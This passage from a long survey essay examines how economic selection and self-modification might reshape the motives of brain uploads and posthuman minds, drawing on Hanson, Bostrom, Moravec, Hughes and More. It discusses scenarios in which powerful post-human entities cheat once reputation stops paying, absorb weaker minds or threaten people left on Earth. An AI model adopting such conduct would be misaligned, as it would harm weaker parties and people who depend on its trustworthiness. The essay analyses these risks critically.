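If the Anns and Beths leave for other work once the pay drops below their minimums, all thirty lawyers will be Carols. The average minimum in the trade will have fallen from about 33 to 10, although nobody has changed her mind. Clients have no reason to care whether Carol accepts low pay because she is frugal, because she loves contract law, or because she thinks almost any life is better than none.

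The example assumes that the Carols compete with each other. Once the wage is below 30, they have no other rivals, so they could agree to stop copying at 29 and earn nearly three times as much. Hanson said in a footnote that his argument needs enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He later told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would have to cover the computer hardware, a share of the training costs, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, doubted that a family of copies could hold out for more. The reader argued that if one copy has to choose between death and a lower wage, its defection alone is enough to destroy everyone's margin. Whether the Carols collude affects how well they live much more than it affects what lawyers want, since lawyers who are copies of Carol have her values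 at either wage.

Hanson thought the upload population could stop growing either because almost no capable upload thought copies worth making at the going wage, or because wages had fallen so low that uploads couldn't work properly on any less. Among people today who would make productive uploads, few would work for bare subsistence, so with typical values the growth would stop early. But he didn't expect values to stay typical, because the few willing to work for so little would multiply.

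### How fast one lineage could take over

A second invented example shows how quickly this might happen. Out of 1,000 uploads, only one is willing to make copies, and its line keeps doubling while the other 999 make none. After five doublings the line has 32 members, about 3% of the population, and might go largely unnoticed. After ten it has 1,024 members, or about 51%, and after twenty it has over a million, or 99.9%. At one doubling a month, twenty doublings take less than two years, and the other 999 uploads are all still alive and want exactly what they wanted at the start.

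Similar selection can happen among ordinary people, but much more slowly. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families had averaged nine children for a century. A Hutterite child takes many years to grow up and may then leave the community. An upload can be copied as fast as a factory can build a brain and body for it, and the copy begins life with all its parent's convictions. Hanson accepted that people also pick up values from people other than their parents, but he thought this would matter less when copying was so reliable.

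Real growth would be less smooth than in the example. New workers learn most jobs by watching their colleagues, which takes time. Hanson also thought that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that need creativity, because its members would think too much alike. One lineage might take over contract law, where clients like a standard product with a reputation, but make little progress in other trades.

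Lenders could speed up this selection. They would want borrowers who would keep working and repaying as wages fell, so Hanson expected them to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He thought they might also refuse to lend to any upload whose copies had defaulted on purpose. That would favour honesty about debts, but not kindness to people uninvolved in the loan.

Chance could also affect what uploads want, because the first people scanned might be an odd sample of humanity even before any uploads competed for jobs. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if even the earliest uploads ran very fast. Many of the first might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, because scientists might find it easier to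 get legal permission to dissect their brains. People who arrange to be frozen probably have an unusually strong wish to go on living.

### What the winners would want

Hanson expected selection to favour whatever values led a lineage to get the greatest long-term financial return on its investments, including new copies, new skills and leisure. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having lots of them would become numerous for a while, but they would fall behind in wealth and then in population. Those who were too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose ground. He expected uploads to give up "frills", pleasures that didn't contribute enough to long-term productivity. On this account, a lawyer would still take a holiday if she worked better after it.

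Hanson also expected a calmer attitude to death. Sometimes a copy might have a small chance of earning a lot and a large chance of running out of money, in which case it would lose its brain and body. Many people would refuse to take part. Others might compare such a death to forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since they would lose only what had happened since the copy was made. Hanson thought the second group would become more common.

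Selection would favour uploads who are relaxed about losing a copy but careful about the fortunes of the whole lineage. Suppose a lineage pays 1 for each of a hundred copies, and each copy independently has a one-in-ten chance of earning 20. About ten succeed and earn 200 in total, which doubles the lineage's money. A lineage whose members won't risk losing a copy never gets this return, but one that staked everything on a single such copy would probably be ruined. Ordinary humans have only one body each, so a single fear of death covers both kinds of loss.

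Hanson thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to change. He expected that early technology could not create a baby's brain from scratch, or upload a child's brain and then model its development correctly. Even once it could, children would be expensive, and their main benefit would be a new perspective, which other adults could provide more cheaply.

But selection can get rid of a wish without changing it. Plenty of adults have never wanted children, and Carol may be one of them. If she is, the wish for children could almost disappear from the population within a couple of years, even though every copy of Ann and Beth still wanted a family as much as ever.

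The same is true of the other values Hanson discussed. His winners are human minds of an unusual kind that already exists: people who live cheaply, work constantly and care little for luxury. An ordinary person who met one as an upload would easily recognise her as human. Competition could therefore leave every upload with human motives while making the motives of most people today rare in the population.

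This is a serious problem for anyone relying on fellow-feeling to keep uploads safe. Under Hanson's reasoning, people who care about strangers have no special advantage, and kindness that isn't profitable counts as a frill by his definition. If one lineage gives a tenth of its income to help ordinary humans and another spends that tenth on new copies, the second will grow faster unless the first lineage's generosity brings in business.

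### The economics of inherited preferences

Hanson took part of his Darwinian argument from economists who were not writing about uploads. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked what people would come to want in such a world. In their model, population size depends on people's choices, and natural selection acts on the preferences behind those choices. At equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the greatest biological fitness that the available resources allow, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

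People in the model also end up following economists' golden rule of saving. They behave as if they were adding up the well-being per head of their own and all future generations, weighting each generation equally. This happens because people who save and work this way leave more descendants, and it doesn't require anyone to care about posterity in the abstract.

Which preferences selection favours depends on the environment. Collins's *Natural selection and saving* explains that, in the model, harsh environments favour people who like to work and accumulate capital. An upload that has to rent the hardware it runs on lives in a harsh environment in roughly this sense. The model describes the end result of selection, but it doesn't show that an upload economy would last long enough to reach it. Hanson filled that gap with his argument about the speed of copying.

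Hanson (1997) returned to the subject in *Evolved Preferences*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list in April 1997. He began with the hope that people like us might dominate a rich future civilisation and value what we value, and asked whether evolution would allow it. He reported Hansson and Stuart's finding that sexual reproduction in a stable population should on average lead people to value benefits one generation away about half as much as present ones. A natural explanation is that a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Since a copy carries everything its original had, there would be no reason for selection to favour this kind of impatience in uploads.

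Hanson also cited work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley on the investment habits that asexual reproduction favours. They found that it selects for patience, accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility of wealth, which means valuing each doubling of one's money equally. Someone with these preferences will never risk total ruin for any prize. Hanson concluded that the future might belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", people who update their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. He contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate science fiction. Both kinds of people already exist, but the young men are probably closer to most readers' idea of human drives.

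### Bostrom's world of work without enjoyment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought selection might go much further than this. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which cites Hanson's essay, he asked why anyone should trust evolution to keep producing things we value. In a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest workers do repetitive, high-intensity work all the time to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, with no time for love, jokes, sport, art or friendship. Bostrom wanted to show that nobody has good grounds for ruling this outcome out, though he didn't predict it.

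He reasoned that people enjoy these things because the enjoyment was useful to their ancestors. Humans are already badly adapted to maximising their descendants in the modern world. A man who wanted as many as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and very few men do. We can live this way because human reproduction is slow and the economy has been growing faster than the population. An upload population might double in days. If a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them copy freely, it would quickly go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

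Bostrom had several doubts about the hope that uploads might go on dancing and writing poetry to show off, as peacocks display their tails. Many such displays help animals attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mating. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities, much as a bank asks for a customer's financial statements and ignores an expensive watch. And some displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth keeping.

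Selection alone seems unlikely to turn Hanson's uploads into a joyless workforce. It can choose only among people who exist, and few people do difficult work well for years without enjoying any of it. A market that chose among ordinary human minds would probably favour people who enjoy working, which would leave plenty of enjoyment but much less variety. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, raises the question of whether happiness helps people to work harder. If it does, a joyless workforce would need minds from outside the human range, perhaps uploads that had rewritten themselves or handed over parts of their thinking to specialists.

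Bostrom's remedy would apply however far selection went. He wanted to preserve agents he called "eudaemonic", which stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. He thought society couldn't prevent the other kind from appearing, because some people alive today would already make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to do it. Society would instead have to change what counts as fit, for example by taxing the relentless workers and subsidising the eudaemonic agents until both kinds could thrive.

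A single country couldn't do this for long, because countries that let the hardest workers multiply would produce more and eventually marginalise it. Countries that saw this coming might abandon the policy even earlier. Bostrom therefore thought that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. He warned that creating one might also increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny, so he didn't claim that people should start building it now.

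Bostrom distinguished between being driven to extinction and becoming an ever smaller part of the world. He doubted that the eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, and he thought it would be a disaster even if they could, because others would use up the space, matter and sunlight that might have supported better lives. This is a possible reply to the objection that the 999 uploads in the earlier example come to no harm, so nobody needs to intervene. Hanson had described the milder outcome, a shrinking share of the world, in 1994 without calling it a disaster. He told readers who didn't want many copies of themselves to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

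### Hughes's objection

James Hughes, a bioethicist, attacked Hanson's essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling the future it described a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson found out in 2006, and they argued about it on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list. They published an edited version with closing remarks as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Hughes thought Hanson was welcoming a kind of social Darwinism in which the uploads who wanted unions and minimum wages died out and the obedient ones remained. Hanson replied that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation. He said he had started with a lightly regulated market because economists usually analyse the simplest case first.

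Hughes's more useful point was that governments help decide which workers do well. Employers already prefer people who work long hours and never organise, and the law limits how far they can act on that preference. He suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, even for people on drugs that keep them alert, and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. He also wanted every upload to spend at least 30% of its processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. This rule would protect Hanson's frills, because an upload who would rather work all the time would have much less advantage over one who liked to read novels. Hughes also wanted to limit copying, and argued that this would wrong nobody because people who don't yet exist have no rights.

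Hanson thought that people who might exist should count morally, so preventing vast numbers of worthwhile lives would be a real loss. His stronger objection was practical. Suppose that running an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets the minimum wage at $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can hire them legally for $1 million a year, or he can secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies presumably won't report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to become a haven. Hanson concluded that this would take global governance, and Hughes agreed.

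A minimum wage wouldn't be enough to protect ordinary human values. If every lawyer had to charge the same fee, clients would pick the ones who did the most work for it, so selection would continue, based on effort. Hanson said avoiding selection would also require severe limits on the number of copies made of each upload.

Hughes and Hanson never agreed on whom to help. Hughes wanted to move money from the rich to the poor, and Hanson repeatedly asked him who the poor would be. Each of a million copies of Carol is very poor, but together they may have more members and more total income than any other family. Hughes admitted that the question troubled him and suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

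David Brin commented on the exchange and mostly sided with Hanson. He compared Hanson's uploads to life in the early seas, where simple creatures multiplied until they ran out of resources. Parents who invest heavily in a few young had no obvious place there, and Brin thought such parenting reached the sea mostly with mammals that had developed it on land. By this comparison, parental devotion arises under particular conditions, and uploads might lose it if those conditions went away.

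### What changed in *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded the essay into a book, renamed uploads "ems", short for emulations, and added rough numbers to the main economic argument. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Most of the wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. The economist Bryan Caplan disliked much of the book but accepted this part. In Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thought it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software.

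The typical winner in the book's *Introduction* looks different from Carol. Hanson's 1994 essay focused on the people willing to work for the least, whereas most ems in the book are workaholics who love their jobs and are as able as Olympic medalists, billionaires or heads of state. The change is smaller than it seems, because a footnote to the essay explained that he meant wages per product, not per hour. By that measure, a lawyer who wanted twice Carol's income but drafted three times as many contracts would have undercut her.

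Caplan thought Hanson still hadn't taken selection far enough. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who were content to serve their employers. If they were, em society would be roughly the opposite of most of what Hanson's book describes. Hanson predicts that ems will tend to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable because he thinks productive people tend to have these traits. That might be true of people who manage large companies today but not of whoever would be best at drafting contracts for a thousand years, so evidence from today's workers can't settle which people would make the most productive ems.

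The book adds selection among different moments in one person's life, which the essay barely touched on. Hanson suggests that employers might replace a depressed or lovesick em with a copy saved before the trouble began, rather than try to cure it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a similar trick with holidays. An em takes a holiday every day, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure. The employer gets cheerful workers without changing their desire for rest, though the workers almost never get any.

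In Hanson's scenario, most ems at any time would be short-lived copies. He expects them to ask "Do I want to remember this?" where we might ask whether they should die. They would also have less contact with children than we do. He still thinks almost all of them would fall near the range of human variation, and that their values might be closer to those of traditional farmers than to those of people in rich countries today, with more respect for work, religion and hierarchy. Publicity for the revised 2018 paperback still describes an em as "recognizably human".

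Hanson treats laws against copying as a possible variation on his main scenario. He grants that strong global coordination could prevent low wages, but he thinks the surveillance it would need is hard to manage. He asks readers who dislike the em world to consider its residents' view before rejecting it, because most residents would be glad to exist. Alexander replied that he knew his own values were provincial and arbitrary, but would defend them anyway. Selection also weakens the ems' approval as evidence, since the people who would have hated that life mostly made no copies.

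Friendship would survive in Hanson's em world, partly because it helps people work together. Employers would typically copy whole teams at once, and team members would work, socialise and retire together. An em might therefore be as loyal and affectionate as any human, but mainly towards its team and clan. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude but not respect towards ordinary humans.

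## Would uploads remove their human traits in order to compete?

Selection among copies can make most human motives rare without changing any individual, but an upload could also change itself to keep up with its competitors. Moravec described how this might happen in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, written in May 1992 for a talk to the American Library Association. The title plays on the Muppets sketch "Pigs in Space", with uploaded humans as the pigs. Asbahr (1992) posted the text to Usenet that October as *Hans Moravec's Speech*.

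### From a simulated body to purchased thoughts

Moravec imagined a distant future in which intelligent machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into computers. Uploads live there in simulated bodies, alongside artificial minds at least as clever as people. Everyone trades for a living, and the necessities are memory space and computing time. Some minds build new computers, while others work as agents, bankers or artists. Minds that earn too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

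Moravec compared an upload in this economy to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The artificial minds work directly with data, but a human mind needs everything to look like a physical object. Another program might have to appear as an animal or a demon, and an entry in an account as a gold coin. The upload pays for the computing that turns data into these objects and for running the parts of its mind that turn them back into abstractions.

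An upload could first save resources by removing its simulated body and the parts of its mind that interpret raw sense data. By Moravec's figures, a body and its surroundings take a thousand times as much storage as the brain, so an upload without them would need about 99.9% less storage, not counting whatever replaced them. If its rivals had already made this change, an upload would find it hard to refuse.

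Simpler programs would then supply roughly the same experience. The upload would still seem to see faces and colours and to smell things, but the programs would produce only the details it noticed. For example, they would not need to compute the back of somebody's head if the upload never looked at it.

Moravec thought an uploaded human mind would be at a disadvantage against minds designed for the data they handle. It might be tempted to replace some of its "innermost mental processes" with programs bought from the AIs, and to continue bit by bit until its thinking kept no trace of a body. He expected the resulting mind to have wonderful clarity of thought, but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

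The upload makes each purchase voluntarily, and each one helps it stay in business, but by the end it may have lost its original reasons for wanting to.

### The stage at which motives change

Moravec doesn't mention motives anywhere in this sequence, so readers have to infer when they would be lost. Most of them probably survive until the upload starts buying programs to replace its inner mental processes. Bodily drives are more vulnerable, because once the simulated stomach is gone, the upload will feel hungry only if the replacement programs make it hungry. An upload trying to cut costs has little reason to buy programs that do.

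Replacing a mental process needn't change a person's motives. Someone who buys a program to do arithmetic will presumably still love the same people. Bargaining is different. A human negotiator probably works out what other people feel partly by feeling some of it herself, and that sympathy also makes her reluctant to ruin them. A program might predict their distress more accurately without sharing any of it, so if she bought it to negotiate better, she could lose much of her restraint without deciding to.

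In *After Life*, Moravec thought one of an upload's first changes to itself would be to delay boredom, which he described as a mechanism that stops people from wasting time. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's has several minutes to think about a cup as it falls, but it may be too bored to use them. The upload would therefore make boredom set in later than it does for even the most extreme intellectuals. It would do this to take advantage of its new speed, before any rival forced it to. But boredom is also one reason people seek company, so an upload that could work contentedly on one problem for what felt like ten years might spend little time with its friends.

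Moravec also expected uploads to feel an "overwhelming" incentive to replace their own talents with other people's superior ones. They would do this by selectively merging memories, which could transfer attitudes and personalities as well as skills. An upload that wanted only a colleague's talent for physics might therefore also acquire some of the colleague's ambitions.

At the NASA workshop in 1993, Moravec seems to have put the end of humanity at an earlier stage. According to Millis's notes, he said that humans in cyberspace would have to shed the processing that turns sensations into thoughts and thoughts into movements, and link their thoughts directly to the network. He thought this processing formed the borders that keep each person an individual, so he concluded that humans could not exist in cyberspace. His point was about individuality, but it also affects motives, because someone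 whose thoughts ran directly into another person's might find it hard to tell which of them wanted something.

In the notes, the whole sequence also depends on the assumption that Darwinian instincts still operate in cyberspace. An upload that didn't care whether it survived would have no reason to buy anything. The drive to compete would therefore tend to outlast the traits it caused the upload to give up, whereas anyone relying on human sympathy would want the opposite. The audience suggested that minds able to give themselves synthetic pleasure might instead become addicted to it and harmless to everyone else. An upload with a private income might live like that for a long time, but one that had to sell its work would presumably run out of money.

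Moravec (1988) had already made the general argument in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* that competitors keep getting better in every niche, so an immortal can't survive unchanged. He wrote that long-term survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing", in a passage that Hanson liked enough to quote at length on the Extropians' list in 2000. Moravec concluded that it ultimately makes no difference whether uploads or machines carry on our heritage, because the universe will shape them into the same thing.

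If Moravec is right, inherited motives matter only for a while. But his conclusion seems to require that each niche have one best kind of mind, regardless of how that mind originated. He gave no evidence for this, and some niches might suit several kinds equally well. He later predicted enormous diversity among minds in space, although he still expected differences in origin to blur as the minds exchanged designs.

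### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described a similar process in which uploads rent parts of a mind instead of buying them. Researchers gradually learn to isolate the modules that do particular kinds of thinking and connect them to modules from other people's minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the others, so the standard spreads. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a professional language module to express its thoughts, so it sees no need to have those skills itself. Eventually it hires an "executive-module" to scan its goals and manage its life.

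Some uploads might prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom compared them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and expected more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time. Moravec was slightly more optimistic, and thought a few humans might make a living by selling "human-flavored art".

In the worst version of Bostrom's scenario, society is extremely rich and contains structures more intricate than anything alive today, but no conscious person is left to benefit. He noted that companies and states are complex too, yet we don't usually think they have any consciousness beyond that of the people in them. A company could conceivably replace those people with modules, one department at a time, and still make a profit after the last of them had gone. Bostrom worried about a world where none of the machines were conscious, but he had no objection to minds made of silicon.

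Moravec's last stage is less bleak, because it still contains a mind. He doesn't seem to have worried that this mind might not be conscious, and in the same essay he described a chess program's consciousness as "pure chess". People who doubt that chess programs feel anything may find Bostrom's description of the danger more convincing.

The two scenarios also differ in what happens to human motives. Moravec's upload is still a mind, but it may no longer want what the person wanted. Bostrom's executive module has the job of fulfilling the goals it finds, so it might keep pursuing them after the person had effectively disappeared. Someone who cared only about whether human goals survive might count this as a success.

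Both scenarios assume that buying or renting mental parts is cheaper than keeping one's own. Bostrom admitted that this could be wrong, because a mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient bundles could then be minds about as capable as a human's. He cited a 1937 paper by the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that a firm does work itself when using the market would cost more. An upload has a similar problem, because it needs some judgement of its own to tell whether the judgement it rents is good value. Outsourcing might therefore stop well before it reached the core of the mind. Bostrom replied that the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons, which can't exchange parts. That possibility is enough for his argument, because he claimed only that nobody can be confident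 of a good outcome.

He also suggested a "safety pact" for minds that change themselves. An upload could give someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to undo a change within some period if the original would not have approved. This would help with a sequence as gradual as Moravec's, in which each purchase looks small to a mind that has already made the previous ones. A copy that had made none of them could see how much the other had changed. But the copy could restore only the old mind, which would still be too slow to keep its customers.

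### Why Moravec expected Ex-humans to stay decent

A year after *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec was more hopeful. In *The Age of Robots*, he coined the word "Ex" for minds that had left Earth's control, whether they began as people or as companies. The essay argues that choice, reputation and a rarely altered constitution would probably keep Ex-humans decent, and Moravec repeated this argument in a 1994 talk.

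In Moravec's account, Ex-humans would have no laws to obey once they left, and the laws built into Ex-companies would matter less and less as the companies altered themselves. Decency would therefore have to come from the minds themselves or from how others treated them.

Moravec argues for constitutions on the grounds that nobody can foresee all the effects of changing a basic rule. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it applies to aggression as well as kindness. His list of traits with unpredictable long-term effects includes aggressiveness and fecundity as well as generosity and contentment. A cautious Ex-human might leave all of them unchanged, including those that make humans dangerous.

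Moravec also gave examples of designs that survived a complete change of material. Radios went from vacuum tubes to transistors but kept the superheterodyne circuit, and bridges went from stone to iron but kept the arch. These examples suggest an answer to *Pigs in Cyberspace*. An upload might replace every program it runs with purchased ones and still be kind, if kindness were part of its general design and the new programs worked within that design.

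Engineers know what an arch is, but the makers of an early upload would have copied a brain without understanding it. The upload's principles would not be stored in a separate part of that brain. Its kindness might depend on how it recognises faces, what it remembers of its parents and how its simulated hormones behave. The upload would have to identify everything its kindness depended on before it could protect those things, and it might buy the negotiating program before it had done so.

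Moravec accepted that selection would change even constitutions, which he called "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". Exes would alter their own slightly or adopt parts of one another's, and the more effective versions would spread. A constitution is effective, in this sense, if it helps minds to last and multiply, so kindness to the weak would survive only if it helped with that or hindered it very little. A constitution can slow the changes that *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes, but in the long run it is subject to the same competition.

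### When a good reputation is worth keeping

Moravec thinks decency would benefit Exes mainly because of reputation. Whether it does depends on how likely an Ex is to trade again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest deal earns an Ex 1, while cheating earns it 10 once and ends all its future trade. If there is a 99% chance of another deal after each one, an honest Ex can expect about 100 deals in all and earns about ten times as much as a cheat. If the chance is only 50%, it can expect about two deals and would earn more by cheating. Honesty and cheating earn the same when the chance is 90%.

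Moravec's immortals ought to be well above that point, because they might live for millions of years and their neighbours would remember every broken promise. His argument is a good one for minds of roughly equal power that expect to keep trading.

But his frontier is also dangerous. Exes die through miscalculation, clash with one another, and absorb neighbours that fall behind. An Ex that saw itself falling behind might expect only a few more deals, however long its body could last, and so have little to lose by cheating. The same is true of an Ex about to leave for another star, since it might never deal with its neighbours again.

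Large differences in power cause a worse problem. A strong Ex that absorbs a weak one gets its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts, which could easily be worth more than any amount of trade with it. Other Exes might then refuse to deal with the strong one, especially if they thought they might be next. But Moravec expected that any entity that failed to keep up would probably be absorbed, and if everyone absorbs weaker entities, doing so may not harm anyone's reputation. Similarly, a landlord who evicts many tenants can keep an excellent credit rating, because credit bureaus record whether people pay their debts.

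Bostrom pointed out that powerful agents can also take property subtly, for example by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. Perfect memory of broken contracts would not expose this kind of theft, because it breaks no contract. Chislenko was more hopeful about such a society in *Networking in the Mind Age*. He thought its evolution would escape human control, but he expected the descendants of humans and those of machines to have a largely symbiotic relationship. But symbiosis requires each side to have something the other needs, and a former human who had just arrived in space might have little to offer.

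Moravec also allowed for gentler outcomes. He thought superintelligent minds would settle most conflicts by compromise, surrender, joint venture or merger, and that some people might negotiate good terms for their own absorption before they left Earth. He compared these people to graduating students meeting company recruiters, and to Faust soliciting bids for his soul.

A reputation also has to belong to an identifiable individual, but Moravec's Exes change form, divide, merge and trade entire personalities. If a cheat splits in two and one half says it has removed the dishonest part, its neighbours have to decide whether the old record still applies. A cheat might found a colony under a new name. Moravec also expected parasites to evolve from component parts of larger beings, and these would start with no record. Traders could protect themselves by refusing to trust newcomers, but this would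 hurt honest ones, including people fresh from Earth.

Exes might not have to rely on reputation if they could read each other's minds. Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might use mind-scanning and technology for controlling motivation to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. An inspector could then catch a cheat who had a new name or only a week to live. Bostrom thought weaker agents might get good terms by joining the winning side early, while rival coalitions were still competing for members. They would be secure, but their allies would keep the agreement because somebody had fixed the allies' motives in place. Any machine could be made trustworthy in the same way, so the alliance would have no special need for members who used to be human.

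### The bleaker outlook in *Robot*

Moravec reused much of this material in his 1999 book *Robot*. In January 2001 Samantha Atkins, a member of the Extropians' list, doubted that Moravec had ever written that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers from Earth. Jim Fehlinger then typed out the passages he had in mind from the book. They are very close to the 1993 essay, and in both, neighbours eat any entity that fails to keep up.

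Moravec had added that former humans might spend their severance pay on fast starships and escape as "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit", which would make them safe whether or not anyone was decent. He also warned that the genteel life on Earth could not last forever, because something in the growing population of Exes would eventually "come back to bite".

Moravec had suggested in 1993 that law-abiding companies might have to defend the planet against threats from space, but in *Robot* he expected an attack to come eventually. He could still have believed that most Ex-humans would be decent, because an attack would need only one Ex-human whose constitution had drifted far enough, or one successful parasite. For the people on Earth, the behavior of the worst of the powerful Ex-humans would matter more than the decency of the average one.

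## Did the Extropians want to keep human motives?

Moravec's uploads give up their human traits because competition forces them to. The Extropians hoped to change their own traits even without that pressure. Max More, who wrote their statement of principles, called for the removal of psychological limits in its 1992, 1996, 1998 and 2003 versions. He wanted to keep some human motives, such as benevolence and the wish to improve oneself. But he thought each person should choose which ones to keep, and he didn't think a motive was worth keeping just because it was human.

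### What changed in the Extropian Principles

In version 2.01 of *The Extropian Principles*, from August 1992, More sought "personal power" along with intelligence and wisdom. The opening of that version is preserved in a repost on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. By version 2.6, which he posted to the mailing list (More 1996), he had replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness". In version 3.0 (More 1998), he added principles on self-direction and rational thinking. In version 3.11, titled *Principles of Extropy* (More 2003), he stopped writing about what "Extropians" believe and addressed anyone who agreed with the principles.

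| Version | Limits to remove | How to change oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (1992) | Natural, social, biological and psychological | Biological and neurological augmentation |
| 2.6 (1996) | Political, cultural, biological and psychological | Biological and neurological augmentation |
| 3.0 (1998) | Political, cultural, biological and psychological | Augmentation "along with emotional and psychological refinement" |
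| 3.11 (2003) | Political, cultural, biological and psychological | Augmentation and refinement, using technology "in the widest sense" |

The addition of refinement in 1998 is the most important change for human motives. Augmentation gives a person more of something, such as memory or concentration, whereas refining an emotion requires somebody to decide what is wrong with it.

In 1996 More wrote only that people who want to tolerate disagreement must control "the impulses built into the human organism". This was in his section on free markets, and he seems to have meant ordinary self-restraint. Two years later he wrote more bluntly that evolution had left people with "animalistic urges and emotions" that sometimes push them into hostility, conflict, fear and domination. His remedy was still mild, as he hoped people would rise above these urges through self-awareness and respect for others.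 He also described the self as a bundle of desires and drives from both evolution and culture, and said that taking charge of oneself means choosing among them. On that view, values learned from culture have no more automatic authority than evolved drives such as hunger.

In the 1998 version, More no longer mentioned uploading, which he had listed in 1996 among the ways to conquer death. He also dropped a closing passage about "self-programming" posthumans. He was less specific about technology than before but more open about the aim, writing that Extropians go beyond many humanists in proposing fundamental alterations to human nature.

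By 2003 More's writing had become more cautious. He had earlier wanted technology to overcome the "natural" limits of our biology and culture, but now wanted it to overcome qualities that were natural "but harmful". He also replaced expansion into the universe with growth "in healthy directions". These changes imply that some natural traits are harmless and some directions of growth are unhealthy, but he didn't say how to identify either.

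All three later versions contain nearly the same sentence, in which people use the "evolutionary gift" of their intelligence to shrug off the limits of their natural heritage. Evolution produced both the gift and the limits, so More evidently sorted inherited traits by whether he approved of them, as most people do. This raises the question of what standard he used.

### Which motives More would have kept

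In *From Human to Posthuman*, which uses the pre-1998 names of the Extropian principles, More defined posthumans partly by their psychology. He expected them to have "a different motivational structure from humans", or at least the ability to change the one they had. His examples were control over mood and over the orientation, intensity and timing of sexual desire. He thought people had already taken the first steps by using drugs such as Prozac.

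In the same essay he listed values, feelings and emotional responses among the things an upload would carry over from the biological brain. He then gave two advantages of the new hardware: thought could run a million times faster, and it should be far easier to modify. Hanson expected uploads to keep their motives at first because nobody would understand the copied brain well enough to edit it, whereas More looked forward to the time when people would understand it that well.

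He most clearly wanted to keep the drive for transcendence, which he saw in people's need for heroes and, in a distorted form, in religion. He thought people should harness it rationally rather than try to eradicate it, partly because overcoming limits comes naturally to us. But hostility comes naturally too, and he wanted people to rise above that, so naturalness can't be the whole reason. He may have valued the drive because he valued the progress it produces. A mind that wants to improve itself might well choose to keep that wish.

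More also expected the improved person to be kind. His 1993 *Extropy* essay, "Technological Self-Transformation", discussed Nietzsche's Übermensch, a type of human who would surpass ordinary people. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay about the movement, quotes him as saying that this figure "is not the blond beast and plunderer" and would "exude benevolence" from an excess of health and self-confidence. More seems to have thought that cruelty comes from weakness or fear, so stronger people would have less need of it. That is true of some bullies, but other people are cruel because they are confident that nobody can stop them, and more power would make them more confident.

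In 1999 More wrote "A Letter to Mother Nature". In the opening, as Great Thoughts Treasury reproduces it, he thanks her for making us but says she has in many ways done "a poor job with the human constitution". His complaints included poor impulse control and tribal, xenophobic urges. He then proposed seven amendments. Under the sixth, people would reshape their motives and emotional responses in ways they individually considered healthy.

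Together, these texts make More's preferences fairly clear. He would have kept the wish to live, curiosity, reason, benevolence and the drive for transcendence, and discarded or tamed hostility, domination, tribalism and the need for dogmatic certainty. He would have made sexual desire and mood adjustable. Many people who worry about superhuman minds would be happy with these choices.

The Extropians' standard for changing human motives was each person's own judgement. In 1998 Max More wrote that people could use new technologies to advance themselves "according to our personal values". Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a later essay, describes refined emotions as more joy and less anger, "or whatever changes each individual prefers". By that standard, someone could also choose to feel less pity. Because More opposed coercion and wanted to improve other people only by example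 and argument, an Extropian society would have had no obvious way to stop that person before they hurt anyone.

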